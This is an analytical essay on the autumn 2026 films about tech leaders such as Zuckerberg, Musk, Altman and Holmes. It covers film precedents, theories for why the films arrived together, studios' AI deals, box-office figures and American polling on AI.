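The 2022 series are the nearest thing to an earlier wave. "Super Pumped", "The Dropout" and "WeCrashed" began within three weeks of one another and depicted living people under their own names. But investors had already pushed out Kalanick and Neumann, and a jury had convicted Holmes two months before her series started. An article in Filmmaker Magazine argued that Kalanick and Neumann took the blame so that the business of disruption could carry on. Because all three founders were already disgraced, the series could leave viewers with the comfortable idea that the industry had dealt with its bad characters.

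### The love affair and the Bond villain

Margaret O'Mara, the historian Pandey interviewed for Axios, thinks the popular understanding of Silicon Valley and its products "has changed drastically". She compares the public's relationship with technology to a love affair of the kind that ends fast. Pandey extends the idea to films. On this account, Hollywood was infatuated with technology for as long as its audience was. Pandey counts "Something Ventured", an admiring documentary about venture capitalists, among the films of the happier years.

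Musk's history on screen fits O'Mara's account fairly well. "Iron Man" (2008) introduced Tony Stark, a technology billionaire presented as preferable to governments and armies. According to Ynetnews, Robert Downey Jr. based his Stark partly on Musk, who appeared briefly in "Iron Man 2". By the end of 2022 some viewers were taking the idiotic Miles Bron of "Glass Onion" for a parody of Musk, although Johnson had written the film well before Musk bought Twitter. The affair did end, but not especially fast, since it took more than ten years.

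Castillo argues that the films themselves have changed. In her account, Jobs and Gates began as Horatio Alger heroes, named for the nineteenth-century novelist whose poor boys rise by hard work. "The Social Network" then showed the selfishness beneath the start-up's shiny surface, and by 2026 the founder had become something like a Bond villain.

The dates don't support such a neat progression. "The Social Network" came out three years before "Jobs" and five before "Steve Jobs", so the two films Castillo calls breathless followed the one that supposedly ended the innocence. Tech villains also appeared much earlier. In "A View to a Kill" (1985), the Bond villain Max Zorin, played by Christopher Walken, makes microchips and plans to destroy Silicon Valley to corner the market. In "Antitrust" (2001), Tim Robbins plays a software billionaire who closely resembles Gates and whose company has programmers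 murdered for their code.

Films have shown both heroic and murderous founders for decades. There are probably fewer films like "Jobs" now and more like "Glass Onion", but a critic's selection of examples isn't enough to measure the change.

### An old villain in a hoodie

Rich villains are almost as old as cinema. In D. W. Griffith's "A Corner in Wheat" (1909), a speculator buys up the wheat supply, doubles the price of bread and suffocates under his own grain. Orson Welles based much of "Citizen Kane" (1941) on William Randolph Hearst, a living press magnate, though he gave the character a different name. Hearst's newspapers refused to advertise the film, much as X refused to advertise "Musk" in 2026.

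*Prometheus by the Bay* (Hunter and Street, 2023) makes the most careful case for continuity. It studies three science-fiction films, "Terminator: Genisys" (2015), "Ant-Man" (2015) and "Venom" (2018), and calls the Silicon Valley capitalist a new type of villain, but traces his ancestry to the mad scientists of 1930s horror, the crooked financiers of "Wall Street" (1987) and 1990s films that portrayed the internet as a threat. He is new because he runs a private corporation and wants profit and power as well as knowledge, whereas Victor Frankenstein worked alone and wanted knowledge. When an invention looks dangerous, he thinks first about what it might earn.

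Some of these characters are partly modeled on real people. The villain of "Ant-Man" meditates every morning, like Jobs, and is paranoid about security, like Holmes. The villain of "Venom" spends his company's profits on space exploration, like Musk, and tests an alien organism on unwilling human subjects. In "Terminator: Genisys", the headquarters of the company that dooms humanity resembles Oracle's, and two of the film's producers are children of Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison. Each film grossed more than $440 million, so this kind of villain reached a far larger audience than most dramas about real founders.

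These films also weaken Siegler's claim that Hollywood has only now focused on Dr. Frankenstein instead of his monster. Hunter and Street found that three blockbusters already had a Dr. Frankenstein figure who runs a company.

By March 2023 Coyle was calling the "tech bro", the brash young man of the start-up world, "Hollywood's favorite villain". His examples include a biotech overlord in "Spiderhead", a video-game mogul in "Free Guy" and the guru who may doom the Earth in "Don't Look Up". Mark Rylance, who plays the guru, also plays the cautious Hinton in "Artificial". Coyle describes the type as a hoodie-wearing descendant of the mad scientist, a man who thinks he is the hero and whose hubris ends in catastrophe.

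Musk had noticed too, and in 2022 he complained on Twitter that Hollywood wouldn't write even one story about a start-up "where the CEO isn't a dweeb and/or evil". Coyle thought the distrust went deeper than any jealousy the film industry felt towards Silicon Valley. Netflix, itself a disrupter, had released "Glass Onion", and in a Quinnipiac poll 70% of Americans said social media companies did more harm than good.

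Other writers noticed the same change at other times. In 2022, *Hollywood’s focus on the dark side of tech could change American attitudes*, a post on the business writer Josh Bernoff's blog, suggested that the new television dramas might make the industry less admired. Ynetnews wrote in autumn 2025 that only the villain remained, and by February 2026 Kelly was tired of the character. These accounts are evidence that the change came before autumn 2026. Coyle's feature also reported that Alex Gibney had just announced "Musk", so the type was already familiar when one film in the wave was under way.

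### How "The Social Network" inspired founders

"The Social Network" begins with a young woman telling Zuckerberg that girls will dislike him because he is an asshole, not because he is a nerd. It ends with him alone at a computer, refreshing a page. Many people who wanted to start companies loved the film.

A week before "The Social Network" opened, Hempel (2010), in *The incredibly untrue adventures of Mark Zuckerberg*, predicted that the film would become Facebook's creation myth despite being fiction, and called this "not entirely a bad thing". Some of the best evidence of its later influence comes from Sam Altman. After seeing "Oppenheimer" in July 2023, he wrote on Twitter that he had hoped it would inspire a generation of children to become physicists. He thought it had failed, but that "The Social Network" had managed to do this for start-up founders.

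Fortune (2015) collected comments about Silicon Valley on screen. One chief executive, John Kwan of VeriPic, objected that the film made getting an investment look as simple as receiving a signed cheque. He was complaining that it misled people about how to start a company, and he doesn't seem to have felt insulted.

Part of the attraction comes from the script, which gives Zuckerberg most of the best lines and leaves him a billionaire. The Drift observes that characters like him turned an outsider's resentment into a business that changed society. That story appeals to a twenty-year-old who feels left out. Facebook was also still popular when the film came out. It had just passed 500 million users, and two months later TIME made Zuckerberg its Person of the Year.

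Something similar had happened with "Wall Street". Its star, Michael Douglas, has often described meeting men who told him they had gone into finance because of Gordon Gekko, the criminal he played. Films that make greed exciting can attract people to an industry even when the plot punishes the greed, and in "The Social Network" Zuckerberg's punishment is mainly loneliness.

Sorkin also sent a mixed message. Filmmaker Magazine found David Fincher's direction thoroughly cynical but thought Sorkin's script lacked a clear target. When Sorkin accepted a Golden Globe in January 2011, he told Zuckerberg that the woman in the first scene was wrong, and that he had turned out to be "a great entrepreneur, a visionary, and an incredible altruist". Zuckerberg responded shrewdly to the film. He reportedly took Facebook's headquarters staff to see it and joined Jesse Eisenberg on "Saturday Night Live",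 and he didn't say that it had hurt him until 2014. The Ringer (2020) thought that as Zuckerberg retreated behind public relations, people looked to the film for clues about what he was like.

Siegler wondered whether Sorkin wrote "The Social Reckoning" to atone for the first film. Sorkin's own comments are milder. According to *The Social Network was a cautionary tale, says Aaron Sorkin*, he was surprised that younger viewers found the first film inspirational, and he regards its Zuckerberg as an antihero, not a villain. Rory Doherty, in The A.V. Club's *Mark Zuckerberg stopped being compelling when Aaron Sorkin decided he was tragic* (2026), argues that Sorkin's admiration for Zuckerberg survives even in the new film, where Strong's Zuckerberg opposes censorship on principle and that principle becomes his tragic flaw.

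Eisenberg turned down the new film, but he called being in the first one an honour, according to The A.V. Club's *Jesse Eisenberg still wants nothing to do with Mark Zuckerberg* (2026). He didn't want "to be associated with that guy again" and spend a year of interviews discussing technology that doesn't interest him. Six years after the first film, he had been willing to play Superman's enemy Lex Luthor as a tech bro.

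### What was new in 2026

Using real names wasn't new. *The Five Most Memorable Depictions of Tech Founders* (Bullmore, 2026) lists Holmes, Neumann, Jobs, Zuckerberg and Mike Lazaridis of BlackBerry, all of them real people. But only Zuckerberg was still running his company when the film or series came out. Jobs was dead, and the other three had lost or left their positions.

"The Social Network" is therefore the important precedent. It portrayed a real, living founder at the height of his power, often cruelly, but it was a single film, and its writer praised the man from an awards stage. In autumn 2026, three films gave Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman this treatment within three months, and their makers were much less inclined to apologise. Holmes fits the older pattern of the founder who has already fallen, and Nathan Fielder and Lance Oppenheim treat her more gently than the other filmmakers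 treat the three men, who still have power. In 2022, by contrast, dramas portrayed disgraced founders under their own names, while the powerful ones appeared, if at all, through the fictional character Miles Bron.

The change from fictional CEOs such as Miles Bron to real ones matters because audiences can boycott a real CEO's products. A person who leaves "The Social Reckoning" angry can delete an Instagram account, and one who dislikes the Altman of "Artificial" can stop using ChatGPT.

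## Why did four such films arrive together?

Work on all four films began before 2026, so that year's public mood can't be why they were made. Pandey wrote that Hollywood was reflecting the public's growing disillusionment with the tech industry. That may still be true, but the films would have to reflect an earlier disillusionment than the one in the headlines when they opened.

| Film | First known work | Public announcement | Filming | Release date chosen |
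|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Social Reckoning" | Idea for a sequel by January 2019; script by April 2024 | June 2025 | October to December 2025 | September 2025 |
| "Musk" | Around the start of 2023 | March 2023 | From 2023 | By September 2026 |
| "You Can See Everything" | By April 2023 | September 2026 | From April 2023 | By September 2026 |
| "Artificial" | Probably after November 2023 | June 2025 | July to October 2025 | Summer 2026 |

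Alex Gibney told Bahr that several people approached him about a Musk film in early 2023. That March, Screen Daily reported that he had already been working on it for months, which would put the start closer to October 2022, when Musk bought Twitter. Closer Media, one of the companies behind the film, said "now is the moment for a rigorous portrait" of Musk, according to TheWrap's *Alex Gibney Mounts Ambitious Elon Musk Documentary ‘Musk’*. The film reached cinemas three and a half years later. HBO bought the North American television rights in May 2023 and Universal bought the international rights that October, according to the encyclopedia entry *Musk (film)*. Musk was a controversial businessman when they bought the rights, but after the 2024 election he was also an ally of the president, which may help explain why Universal later hesitated.

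The Holmes film also dates from 2023, as *A new Elizabeth Holmes documentary from Nathan Fielder and Lance Oppenheim* (Bell, 2026) confirmed when A24 revealed it. Holmes reported to prison on 30 May that year, so Fielder's 34 days with her began in late April. The project then became so bizarre that Fielder ended up appearing in it, according to *Everything We Know About Nathan Fielder’s Secret Elizabeth Holmes Documentary* (Prada, 2026).

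Aaron Sorkin said in January 2019 that a producer had suggested a sequel to "The Social Network", but the project didn't reach a studio's schedule until 2025. TheWrap's *Sony Dates ‘Social Network’ Follow-Up ‘The Social Reckoning’ for October 2026* reported that Sony chose the opening date more than a year ahead, before filming started. Hollywood North Buzz (2025) listed the shoot in Vancouver from 20 October to 9 December 2025, under the working title "Goliath".

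"Artificial" finished shooting in October 2025, and Amazon was aiming to release it in early 2027. If Amazon had kept the film, autumn 2026 would have had three films about tech leaders, only one of them a drama. Amazon's investment in OpenAI is the most likely reason it let the film go, and if so, that investment helped bring four such films out in the same season.

These dates still allow a weaker version of Pandey's claim. Americans were already sour on technology companies when the filmmakers started work. Fortune (2023) noted in March of that year that at times only one in five Americans had viewed Zuckerberg favorably. The mood of 2026 could also have influenced the editing and marketing, which came last.

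### Coincidence

The asteroid films that Siegler mentions opened less than eight weeks apart, "Deep Impact" on 8 May 1998 and "Armageddon" on 1 July. Film writers call such pairs twin films. They can happen because several studios read the same script, because staff change jobs and take ideas with them, or because a subject is in the news. (Astronomers had watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter in July 1994, so even the standard example of coincidence may have had a cause.)

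Nothing suggests that the makers of the 2026 films copied one another. A24 kept the Holmes film secret until a month before it opened, so its rivals could hardly have been rushing to release their films before it. Two of the release dates also look accidental. Gibney had a two-hour film in 2024 and could have released it then, and "Artificial" came out in 2026 only because Neon wanted it sooner than Amazon did.

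Siegler objects that four films are harder to attribute to chance than two. But the same subject had already produced a cluster larger than a pair in early 2022, with the three television dramas about disgraced founders. Journalists also chose the theme after seeing the release calendar, which makes any cluster look more remarkable than it is. "Digger", in which Tom Cruise plays an oil magnate whose drilling sets off an ecological disaster, opened on 2 October. If one of the four films had been delayed to 2027, a journalist could have grouped "Digger" with the other three and written about a season of villainous bosses.

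Coincidence plausibly explains the exact dates, but not why several groups of filmmakers, working separately, all chose a tech founder as a subject and decided to portray the founder unfavorably.

### The calendar

To compete for the main Oscars, a film normally has to play in American cinemas before the end of December, and distributors believe that voters best remember the films they saw last. The Venice, Telluride and New York festivals, where critics first decide which films are contenders, run from late August into October. "Musk", "You Can See Everything" and "Artificial" each premiered at one of them. "The Social Network" premiered in New York and opened on 1 October 2010, so Sony scheduled the follow-up for almost the same week of the year.

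Lainey Gossip thought the teaser for "Artificial" looked like a classic prestige drama and that Neon was clearly positioning the film as a major awards contender. By early October there was Oscar talk about Andrew Garfield, Yura Borisov and even Jeremy Strong, according to Siegler, who didn't expect much of Strong's film. A24 may also have wanted to release its film before Holmes moves to a halfway house, which Siegler points out is due to happen in 2027. A film about her last weeks of freedom would have felt older after that.

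All this squeezes most of a year's serious films into about four months. A film that is ready in May doesn't come out until September. Four films about tech leaders in one autumn are therefore not much more surprising than four in one year, which is unusual but not astonishing. But the release schedule doesn't explain why these films share a subject, since in most years the serious autumn films are about other things.

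### Revenge on the engineers

Zeitchik sees the four films as the writers' answer to tech leaders who, in his account, thought that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, had made professional writers unnecessary. People in Hollywood have spent years hearing that AI will take their jobs, and now some of them "finally get to say their piece". He also notes that the targets can do little in response. Sorkin, for example, can spend two hours telling the world how angry he is with Zuckerberg, who has no comparable way to reply.

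Hollywood's grievance is real. Its writers went on strike on 2 May 2023 and its actors on 14 July, and both wanted protection from AI as well as better pay. The settlements stopped studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it, and required studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica. The dispute continued, and in September 2025 the actors' union condemned "Tilly Norwood", a computer-generated "actress" whose creators hoped to find an agent for it.

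Zeitchik's theory fits "Artificial" well. In August 2023, during the writers' strike, Simon Rich published an essay in TIME about jokes by an OpenAI model that gave him nightmares as a screenwriter, and he later wrote the film. The theory fits the other films badly. Gibney had begun "Musk" months before the strike, and Fielder was already filming Holmes when it started. Sorkin has said he was angry about the attack on the Capitol, and he was talking about a second Facebook film nearly four years before ChatGPT came out.

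The villains in these films are mostly people who raise money with big promises and then give orders to those who do the work. Engineers aren't really the target, and Zeitchik himself calls Sutskever, the most sympathetic person in "Artificial", an "engineering prodigy".

A theory from Larry Ribstein, a law professor at the University of Illinois who died in 2011, fits this pattern better. His paper on business in American films, *Wall Street and Vine*, argues that filmmakers resent capitalists rather than business itself, because directors and writers depend on other people's money and whoever supplies it can interfere with their work. Their films therefore show sympathy for people who make things and hostility towards owners who care only about profit. On this theory, Sutskever resembles a director with a vision, and Altman resembles the producer who flatters him, finds the money and then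 takes over the picture. Holmes fits less well, since the people she cheated were the investors.

Ribstein's theory has trouble explaining the timing, because artists have resented their backers for as long as there have been films. Something would need to have sharpened the resentment or turned it toward technology. One possible cause is that people and companies with technology money now own much of Hollywood. Amazon bought MGM in 2022. Nicole Sperling, who covers Hollywood for the New York Times, said in Marketplace's *Hollywood is releasing a slew of tech films* (2026) that HBO's parent, Warner Bros., now belongs to Skydance. Skydance's head, David Ellison, is a son of Oracle's co-founder. "Musk" is due on HBO in January. Sperling said one could imagine Ellison, who is close to Trump, not wanting it there, but she had seen no hesitation so far.

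So the theory could explain why a screenwriter in 2025 might resent a tech company in particular, but it is hard to test. None of the four films' makers has presented the work as revenge on a financier, and viewers can easily read resentment into almost any film with an unpleasant boss.

### Events

According to Karymova, Politico cited fear of AI, the social media trials and the founders' ties to Trump, all of which helped make the films seem timely in October. These factors explain less well why anyone made the films.

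The court cases came too late to explain the films' timing, since juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta over harm to young users in March 2026, three months after Sorkin had finished shooting. The ties to Trump did change Gibney's documentary, which doubled in length because of Musk's part in the 2024 campaign and then in the government. They may also have slightly changed "The Social Reckoning", which ends with a caption about Facebook dropping its fact-checking programmes, a move Meta announced shortly before Trump's second inauguration. People already feared AI in 2023, when Rich was having his nightmares, but the 2026 surge in that fear came after filming had ended.

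The best available explanation is probably the timing of earlier events. The Haugen leak, Holmes's conviction, Musk's purchase of Twitter and Altman's firing all happened within about 26 months, between September 2021 and November 2023, and each gave a filmmaker a ready-made plot or a reason to start. Films like these take roughly three to five years to reach cinemas after the event, so this cluster of scandals was likely to produce a cluster of films around 2026, and the awards calendar would push them into the same season. This could have happened even if nobody in Hollywood was responding to the public mood.

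News of both dramas broke in June 2025, although Haugen's story was almost four years old by then and Sony could have filmed it sooner. Zuckerberg and Musk had sat near the front at Trump's inauguration that January. A studio might naturally have concluded that audiences were ready to see such men as villains, though no executive seems to have said so publicly.

Sperling's own, simpler answer was that technology has taken over people's lives and its founders are now the richest men in the world, so viewers are curious about how they got there and whether the money corrupted them. On her account, fascination or envy might draw people to these films as much as anger does. That seems right but incomplete, since it would have been nearly as true in 2021.

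### The studios' deals with AI companies

While writers and directors were making these films, studios were signing agreements with AI companies. The main ones, apart from Amazon's with OpenAI, are these:

| Studio | AI company | Terms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney | OpenAI | December 2025: Disney to invest $1 billion and license more than 200 characters for three years to Sora, OpenAI's video generator | Collapsed in March 2026 |
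| A24 | Google DeepMind | June 2026: $75 million deal to develop filmmaking tools; Google may not train its models on A24's library | Current in August 2026 |
| Netflix | InterPositive | 2026: Netflix bought Ben Affleck's start-up, which is developing AI tools for filmmakers | Part of Netflix |
| Lionsgate | Runway | 2024: video model trained on Lionsgate's films and series; since expanded | Current in August 2026 |

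Disney's deal fell through because OpenAI gave up on Sora, so its collapse isn't evidence that Disney had second thoughts about AI. Disney and Universal had sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 for copying their characters. Six months later Disney was willing to license many of its own to OpenAI, so its objection seems to have been to companies that used them without permission. The deal was announced two days after Sorkin finished shooting, so it can't have provoked any of the four films.

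A24 is the most awkward case, because it distributes "You Can See Everything". *What Does AI Creep Mean for Hollywood?* (Faber, 2026) describes a wave of fan criticism over A24's DeepMind deal. Some fans called A24 hypocritical because they had read its recent horror hit "Backrooms" as a critique of AI. The company answered, "We'd rather have a seat at the table than on the sidelines." A24 had turned down "Artificial" that same month, but Google competes with OpenAI, so the DeepMind deal gave A24 no obvious reason to protect Altman.

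Faber worries about where such deals lead. Rich men have pressured filmmakers before, but a newspaper owner like Hearst didn't also supply their equipment. If studios come to depend on a technology company's tools, they may avoid offending it without being asked. They have already begun to depend on such tools. Netflix has said that around 300 of its recent titles used generative AI, mostly for things like crowds and battles.

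The people who make films don't agree about AI either. Guillermo del Toro has said he would "rather die" than use it, and Christopher Nolan calls it a Trojan horse that everybody knows has Greeks inside. James Cameron, Steven Soderbergh and Demi Moore have shown a cautious interest, according to Faber, and Martin Scorsese has backed a start-up that generates images for storyboards. Some people are on both sides. Affleck, who sold his AI company to Netflix, had planned to make the now-stalled film about Peter Thiel with Matt Damon. Darren Aronofsky, who was going to direct a drama about Musk, is also interested in AI filmmaking. Even Gibney's film has a computer-generated Musk, and the title of an International Documentary Association interview with him, *Embrace the Air of Unreality* (2026), suggests he wasn't embarrassed about it.

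Talking about what "Hollywood" thinks of tech companies is therefore misleading. The films are fair evidence of what the few writers and directors who chose these subjects believe, but the companies that paid for the films were betting on what would sell or win prizes. Sony didn't need an opinion about Facebook to want a follow-up to "The Social Network", which cost $40 million to make and grossed about $225 million.

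## Who went to see the films?

Of the three films that have reached cinemas, only the one about Elizabeth Holmes was a hit. Sony's second Facebook film failed in its first weekend, and hardly anyone saw "Musk" in a cinema.

| | "The Social Reckoning" | "You Can See Everything" | "Musk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 9 October | 16 October | 9 October; nationwide 16 October |
| Length | 112 minutes | 174 minutes | 225 minutes |
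| Cinemas | 2,606 | 855, then 2,655 | 4, then 472 |
| First takings | $5.5 million (weekend) | $15 million (weekend) | $27,574 (first day) |
| Takings per cinema | $2,100 | $17,500 | $6,900 (first day) |
| Latest reported total | $5.3 million (opening weekend, revised) | Over $60 million (1 November) | $588,478 (25 October) |
| Reported budget | $30–40 million | – | – |
| Approximate tickets sold | 440,000 | 5 million | 49,000 |

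The takings cover the United States and Canada, which the film industry counts as one market. The exact total for "Musk" comes from a post on the conservative forum Free Republic that is hostile to the film and repeats a pro-Musk account on X (SmokingJoe, 2026, *The Elon Musk hit piece is a box-office flop*). But the total is consistent with The A.V. Club's *Alex Gibney's Musk documentary has already almost vanished from theaters*, which reports, citing the database Box Office Mojo, that the film took in less than $1 million in two weeks.

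Sony had expected "The Social Reckoning" to open with $7 million, according to The A.V. Club's *It's a bad weekend at the box office for The Social Reckoning*. The film took only $3.5 million overseas. Reported budgets range from about $30 million, in Fortune's *The movie about a Facebook whistleblower who leaked incriminating details disappoints* (2026), to about $40 million, in *5 Reasons Why The Social Reckoning Flopped At The Box Office* (Scott, 2026). Cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales, so the film was far from earning back even the lower budget.

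### Eight times as much per cinema

The trade compares films of different sizes by their per-theater average, which is the opening weekend's takings divided by the number of cinemas showing the film. By this measure "You Can See Everything" did more than eight times as well as "The Social Reckoning", although a three-hour film fits fewer showings into a day. (Some reports say it opened on 855 "screens", but The Numbers' *You Can See Everything (2026)* counts 855 theaters, and a multiplex can show one film on several screens.)

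Per-theater averages make small releases look more popular than they are, because the distributor can pick the most promising cinemas and the keenest fans crowd into them. "Musk" opened in four cinemas and averaged $6,894 in each on its first Friday, according to The Numbers' *Musk (2026)*. That was slightly more per cinema than the Holmes film took on its own first Friday. A week later "Musk" was in 472 cinemas and ranked 20th in the country. Its entire reported total, divided among those 472, comes to less than $1,250 each.

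The second weekend of "You Can See Everything" allows a fairer comparison with "The Social Reckoning", because A24 had expanded it to 2,655 cinemas, almost exactly as many as Sony had used. It took $19.5 million, about three and a half times as much as "The Social Reckoning", at a point when most films' takings are already falling. That is about $7,300 per cinema. The A.V. Club's *You Can See Everything is making box office history* gives an average of $18,247 for that weekend, but this seems to be the final figure for the opening one.

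"You Can See Everything" reached number one only in its third weekend, with $10.8 million (Joest, 2026, *You Can See Everything Is Finally Number One At The Box Office*). "Street Fighter" and the superhero film "Clayface" had kept it in second place until then. By that weekend it was the second-highest-grossing film of October (Fuster, 2026, *'You Can See Everything' Helps Surge October Box Office 37%*).

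### How many people is that?

The Holmes film's $60 million equals about 5 million tickets at $12 each, roughly the recent American average. The United States has about 270 million adults, so at most 2% of them had seen the film in a cinema by early November. The true share is a little lower because some tickets went to Canadians, teenagers and people who went twice.

"Musk" sold about 49,000 tickets, or one for every 5,500 adults. "The Social Reckoning" sold about 440,000 in its opening weekend. Even if it eventually sold three times that many, which would be a good result after such a start, the three films together would have sold around 6.4 million tickets, or about one for every 42 adults. Slashdot's *'The Social Reckoning' Bombs with $5.5 Million Opening* (2026) links to a report of a study that found only half of Americans went to a cinema in 2025.

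The decline from "The Social Network" is also steeper in tickets than in dollars. That film opened with $22.4 million in 2010, about four times as much as its successor. Tickets cost a little under $8 then, so it sold more than six times as many tickets.

Much less is known about who these people were. Reports on the three technology films don't break down their audiences by age or sex. Universal did so for "Other Mommy", a horror film that opened on the same day as "The Social Reckoning", and said that its audience was evenly split between men and women and that about two-thirds were aged 18 to 34. Nathan Fielder probably drew a younger crowd than Aaron Sorkin, but that is a guess.

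There is slightly more evidence about whether audiences were satisfied. "The Social Reckoning" received a B- from CinemaScore, which asks opening-night audiences to grade the film they have just seen. This is a mediocre grade, since people who go on the first night usually want to like the film. Fuster (2026), in *'You Can See Everything' Earns Largest Doc Opening in 13 Years*, mentions "sky-high audience scores" for the Holmes film.

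### Which record did it break?

Journalists called the opening of "You Can See Everything" the biggest for a documentary in 13 years, and also the biggest in more than two decades. The first claim is right if films about pop stars count, because the last documentary to open higher was then "One Direction: This Is Us", with about $15.8 million in August 2013. The second is right if they are excluded, which leaves Michael Moore's "Fahrenheit 9/11", which took $23.9 million in 868 cinemas in June 2004. *Why You Can See Everything Defied Expectations At The Box Office* (Scott, 2026) makes the comparison with "Fahrenheit 9/11" and adds that nothing else in the 2010s or 2020s comes close, which is true only if films about pop stars are excluded. Neither claim counts pure concert films, such as Taylor Swift's in 2023, which opened with more than $90 million.

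The A.V. Club's *A lot of people saw You Can See Everything this weekend* makes a third claim, that no film of any kind had had a bigger opening on fewer than 1,000 screens in 20 years. This must also leave out concert films, because one starring Miley Cyrus took about $31 million in 683 cinemas in 2008.

The result is remarkable under any of these definitions. The most successful documentary of 2025, "Becoming Led Zeppelin", made $16 million in its whole run. A24 closed its documentary division that year because the market was so poor.

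### Why "The Social Reckoning" failed

Scott's first reason is the reviews, which IndieWire, quoted by Slashdot, called "blistering". Bad reviews probably hurt, because people who see a serious drama often read about it first. But they don't hurt every film. Critics were at least as harsh about "Other Mommy", and CinemaScore reported a D+, yet it took $27.5 million that weekend.

IndieWire also thought the story lacked urgency. Artificial intelligence now frightens people more than social media does, and Frances Haugen's testimony didn't lead to lasting change at Facebook. The lack of urgency may have put some people off, but it can't be the main explanation, because the Theranos story isn't urgent either. The company closed in 2018, and its blood-testing machine no longer exists.

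Marketing is a better explanation. Sony sold the film as a "companion piece" rather than a sequel. Jacobin's *The Social Reckoning Needed David Fincher* (2026) criticized it as a sequel presented as something else and a political film presented as apolitical, and suggested that audiences had noticed. The film lacked much of what people liked about "The Social Network", including its director and its star. IndieWire pointed out that it concentrates more on Haugen than on Mark Zuckerberg, so audiences saw less of the villain than the posters might suggest.

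Paul Dergarabedian, an analyst at the box-office tracking firm Rentrak, told the Associated Press that topical films sometimes resonate with the culture and sometimes don't. His comparison with "Digger" explains more. Warner Bros. had spent more than $160 million on the Tom Cruise satire, which had opened a week earlier with $8 million and then fell by 60%. So two star-filled films about harmful bosses failed within eight days of each other. Adults were still going to the cinema, though. "Verity", a psychological thriller, took $11.5 million in its second weekend.

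### Two long documentaries on one weekend

"Musk" and "You Can See Everything", each a long documentary about a famous tech leader, went into hundreds of cinemas on 16 October. Critics admired both, but one sold about a hundred times as many tickets as the other, so good reviews can't explain the difference.

The most common explanation for the failure of "Musk" is its length. The Polish site Interia Film's *Słaby debiut "Muska" Alexa Gibneya* ("Weak debut for Alex Gibney's 'Musk'") says in its headline that nobody wants to watch a four-hour colossus. The Holmes film is only 51 minutes shorter, though that difference may have mattered to audiences. The two films also competed directly. The A.V. Club's *Bleeker Street explains why Musk left theaters so quickly* points out that anyone who saw one had little time for the other that weekend.

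The refused advertisements probably hurt "Musk" too, but Meta and YouTube lifted their restrictions three weeks before the nationwide opening, so most of the country could have heard about the film.

When the film vanished from most cinemas after a week, some fans suspected that someone had suppressed it. The A.V. Club suggested that cinemas may simply not have wanted to give up a screen for four hours to a film that few people were watching. Bleecker Street, the distributor, said it had moved the home release forward from 24 November to 6 November. It also said that advance orders were strong, and that "Musk" was one of only two unreleased films in Apple's top 50. The company had an interest in saying so, but many people may have preferred to watch such a long film at home, where they could pause it.

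Monica Castillo of The A.V. Club attributes the success of "You Can See Everything" to a crime story that people already knew from the news and from "The Dropout", two filmmakers with a following, and secrecy that made people want to find out what happened. She calls it "something of a perfect fluke".

Fielder's fans can account for a good opening night but not for the weeks that followed. Without the $1.75 million from Thursday previews, which The Numbers includes in the first Friday's takings, takings rose by 37% from Friday to Saturday. *'You Can See Everything' Bests 'Street Fighter' as Top Movie* (Fuster, 2026) reported that the film took $2.57 million on Monday and beat "Street Fighter", which had opened to twice as much money and was in far more cinemas. People were evidently telling their friends to go. Castillo saw Fielder and Holmes lookalike contests in New York, and a drag act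 that performed the pair to "Every Breath You Take". People who heard that the film was strange and best seen unprepared, a warning nobody needed about Elon Musk, had a good reason to buy a ticket soon, before somebody spoiled it.

### Ticket sales and hostility

These results don't measure how hostile Americans are to technology companies. They show which films people most wanted to see among those showing on the evening they went.

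Hostility toward tech CEOs does not explain which films sold tickets. The two films that attack men who still run enormous companies failed, while the hit was the gentlest of the three, about a woman whose company is gone. "The Social Network" is an even better counterexample, because it drew a far larger opening-weekend audience in 2010 than its successor did, even though Facebook was still popular in 2010.

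The films' failure doesn't show that Americans like these men, either. People who can't stand Musk may be especially reluctant to watch four more hours about him, and people who have already deleted Facebook may see no need to pay $12 to hear reasons for doing so.

Anger can probably sell a documentary when enough people share it and the film gives them something to do together. "Fahrenheit 9/11" was a furious attack on President George W. Bush in an election year, and sold about three times as many tickets on its first weekend as the Holmes film did. But Americans re-elected Bush that November, so several million angry people can fill cinemas for weeks and still be a minority.

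### "Artificial" at Christmas

Distributors often open awards contenders in a few New York and Los Angeles cinemas at the end of December and add more in January. If Neon does this with "Artificial", the first per-theater average will probably look impressive however the film does later. "Fjord", which won the top prize at Cannes, made $124,000 on four screens in its opening weekend in October, an average of $31,000 per screen.

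Advance interest in "Artificial" has come mostly from festivals and the press. The press has covered its premiere, its trailers, and Sam Altman's opinions of the film and of his own walk. Critics and journalists were also very interested in "Musk".

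## What did the public think of AI companies in 2026?

Most Americans were worried about AI in 2026, and most had little confidence in the companies developing it. Both opinions predated the films. Commentary on the films tends to conflate four opinions that pollsters measure separately: what people think of AI as a technology, whether they trust the companies that make it, how they feel about particular leaders, and whether they want the government to regulate it. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day can still want strict laws for OpenAI and have no opinion of Sam Altman.

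### Worry about the technology

The longest record comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization in Washington. Every year since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share of adults who are more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, during ChatGPT's first year. It changed little over the next three years, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports 52% again in June 2026. The share who are more excited has halved since 2021, from 18% to 9%.

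This could be an accident of Pew's wording. To check, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys for the website Our World in Data. All five used probability samples, which means that the pollster picks people at random instead of letting anyone sign up. Each survey found more negative views than positive ones. Four of them were:

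| Pollster and dates (2026) | Adults | Question | Negative | Mixed | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 55% | – | 34% |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 | Does AI do more harm than good, or the reverse? | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 52% | 37% | 9% |
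| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% | – | 42% |

Much of the variation between polls comes from whether they offer a middle option. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and half of them did. Ipsos made people with mixed feelings choose a side, and many chose "good". Strong feelings are mostly negative, though. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

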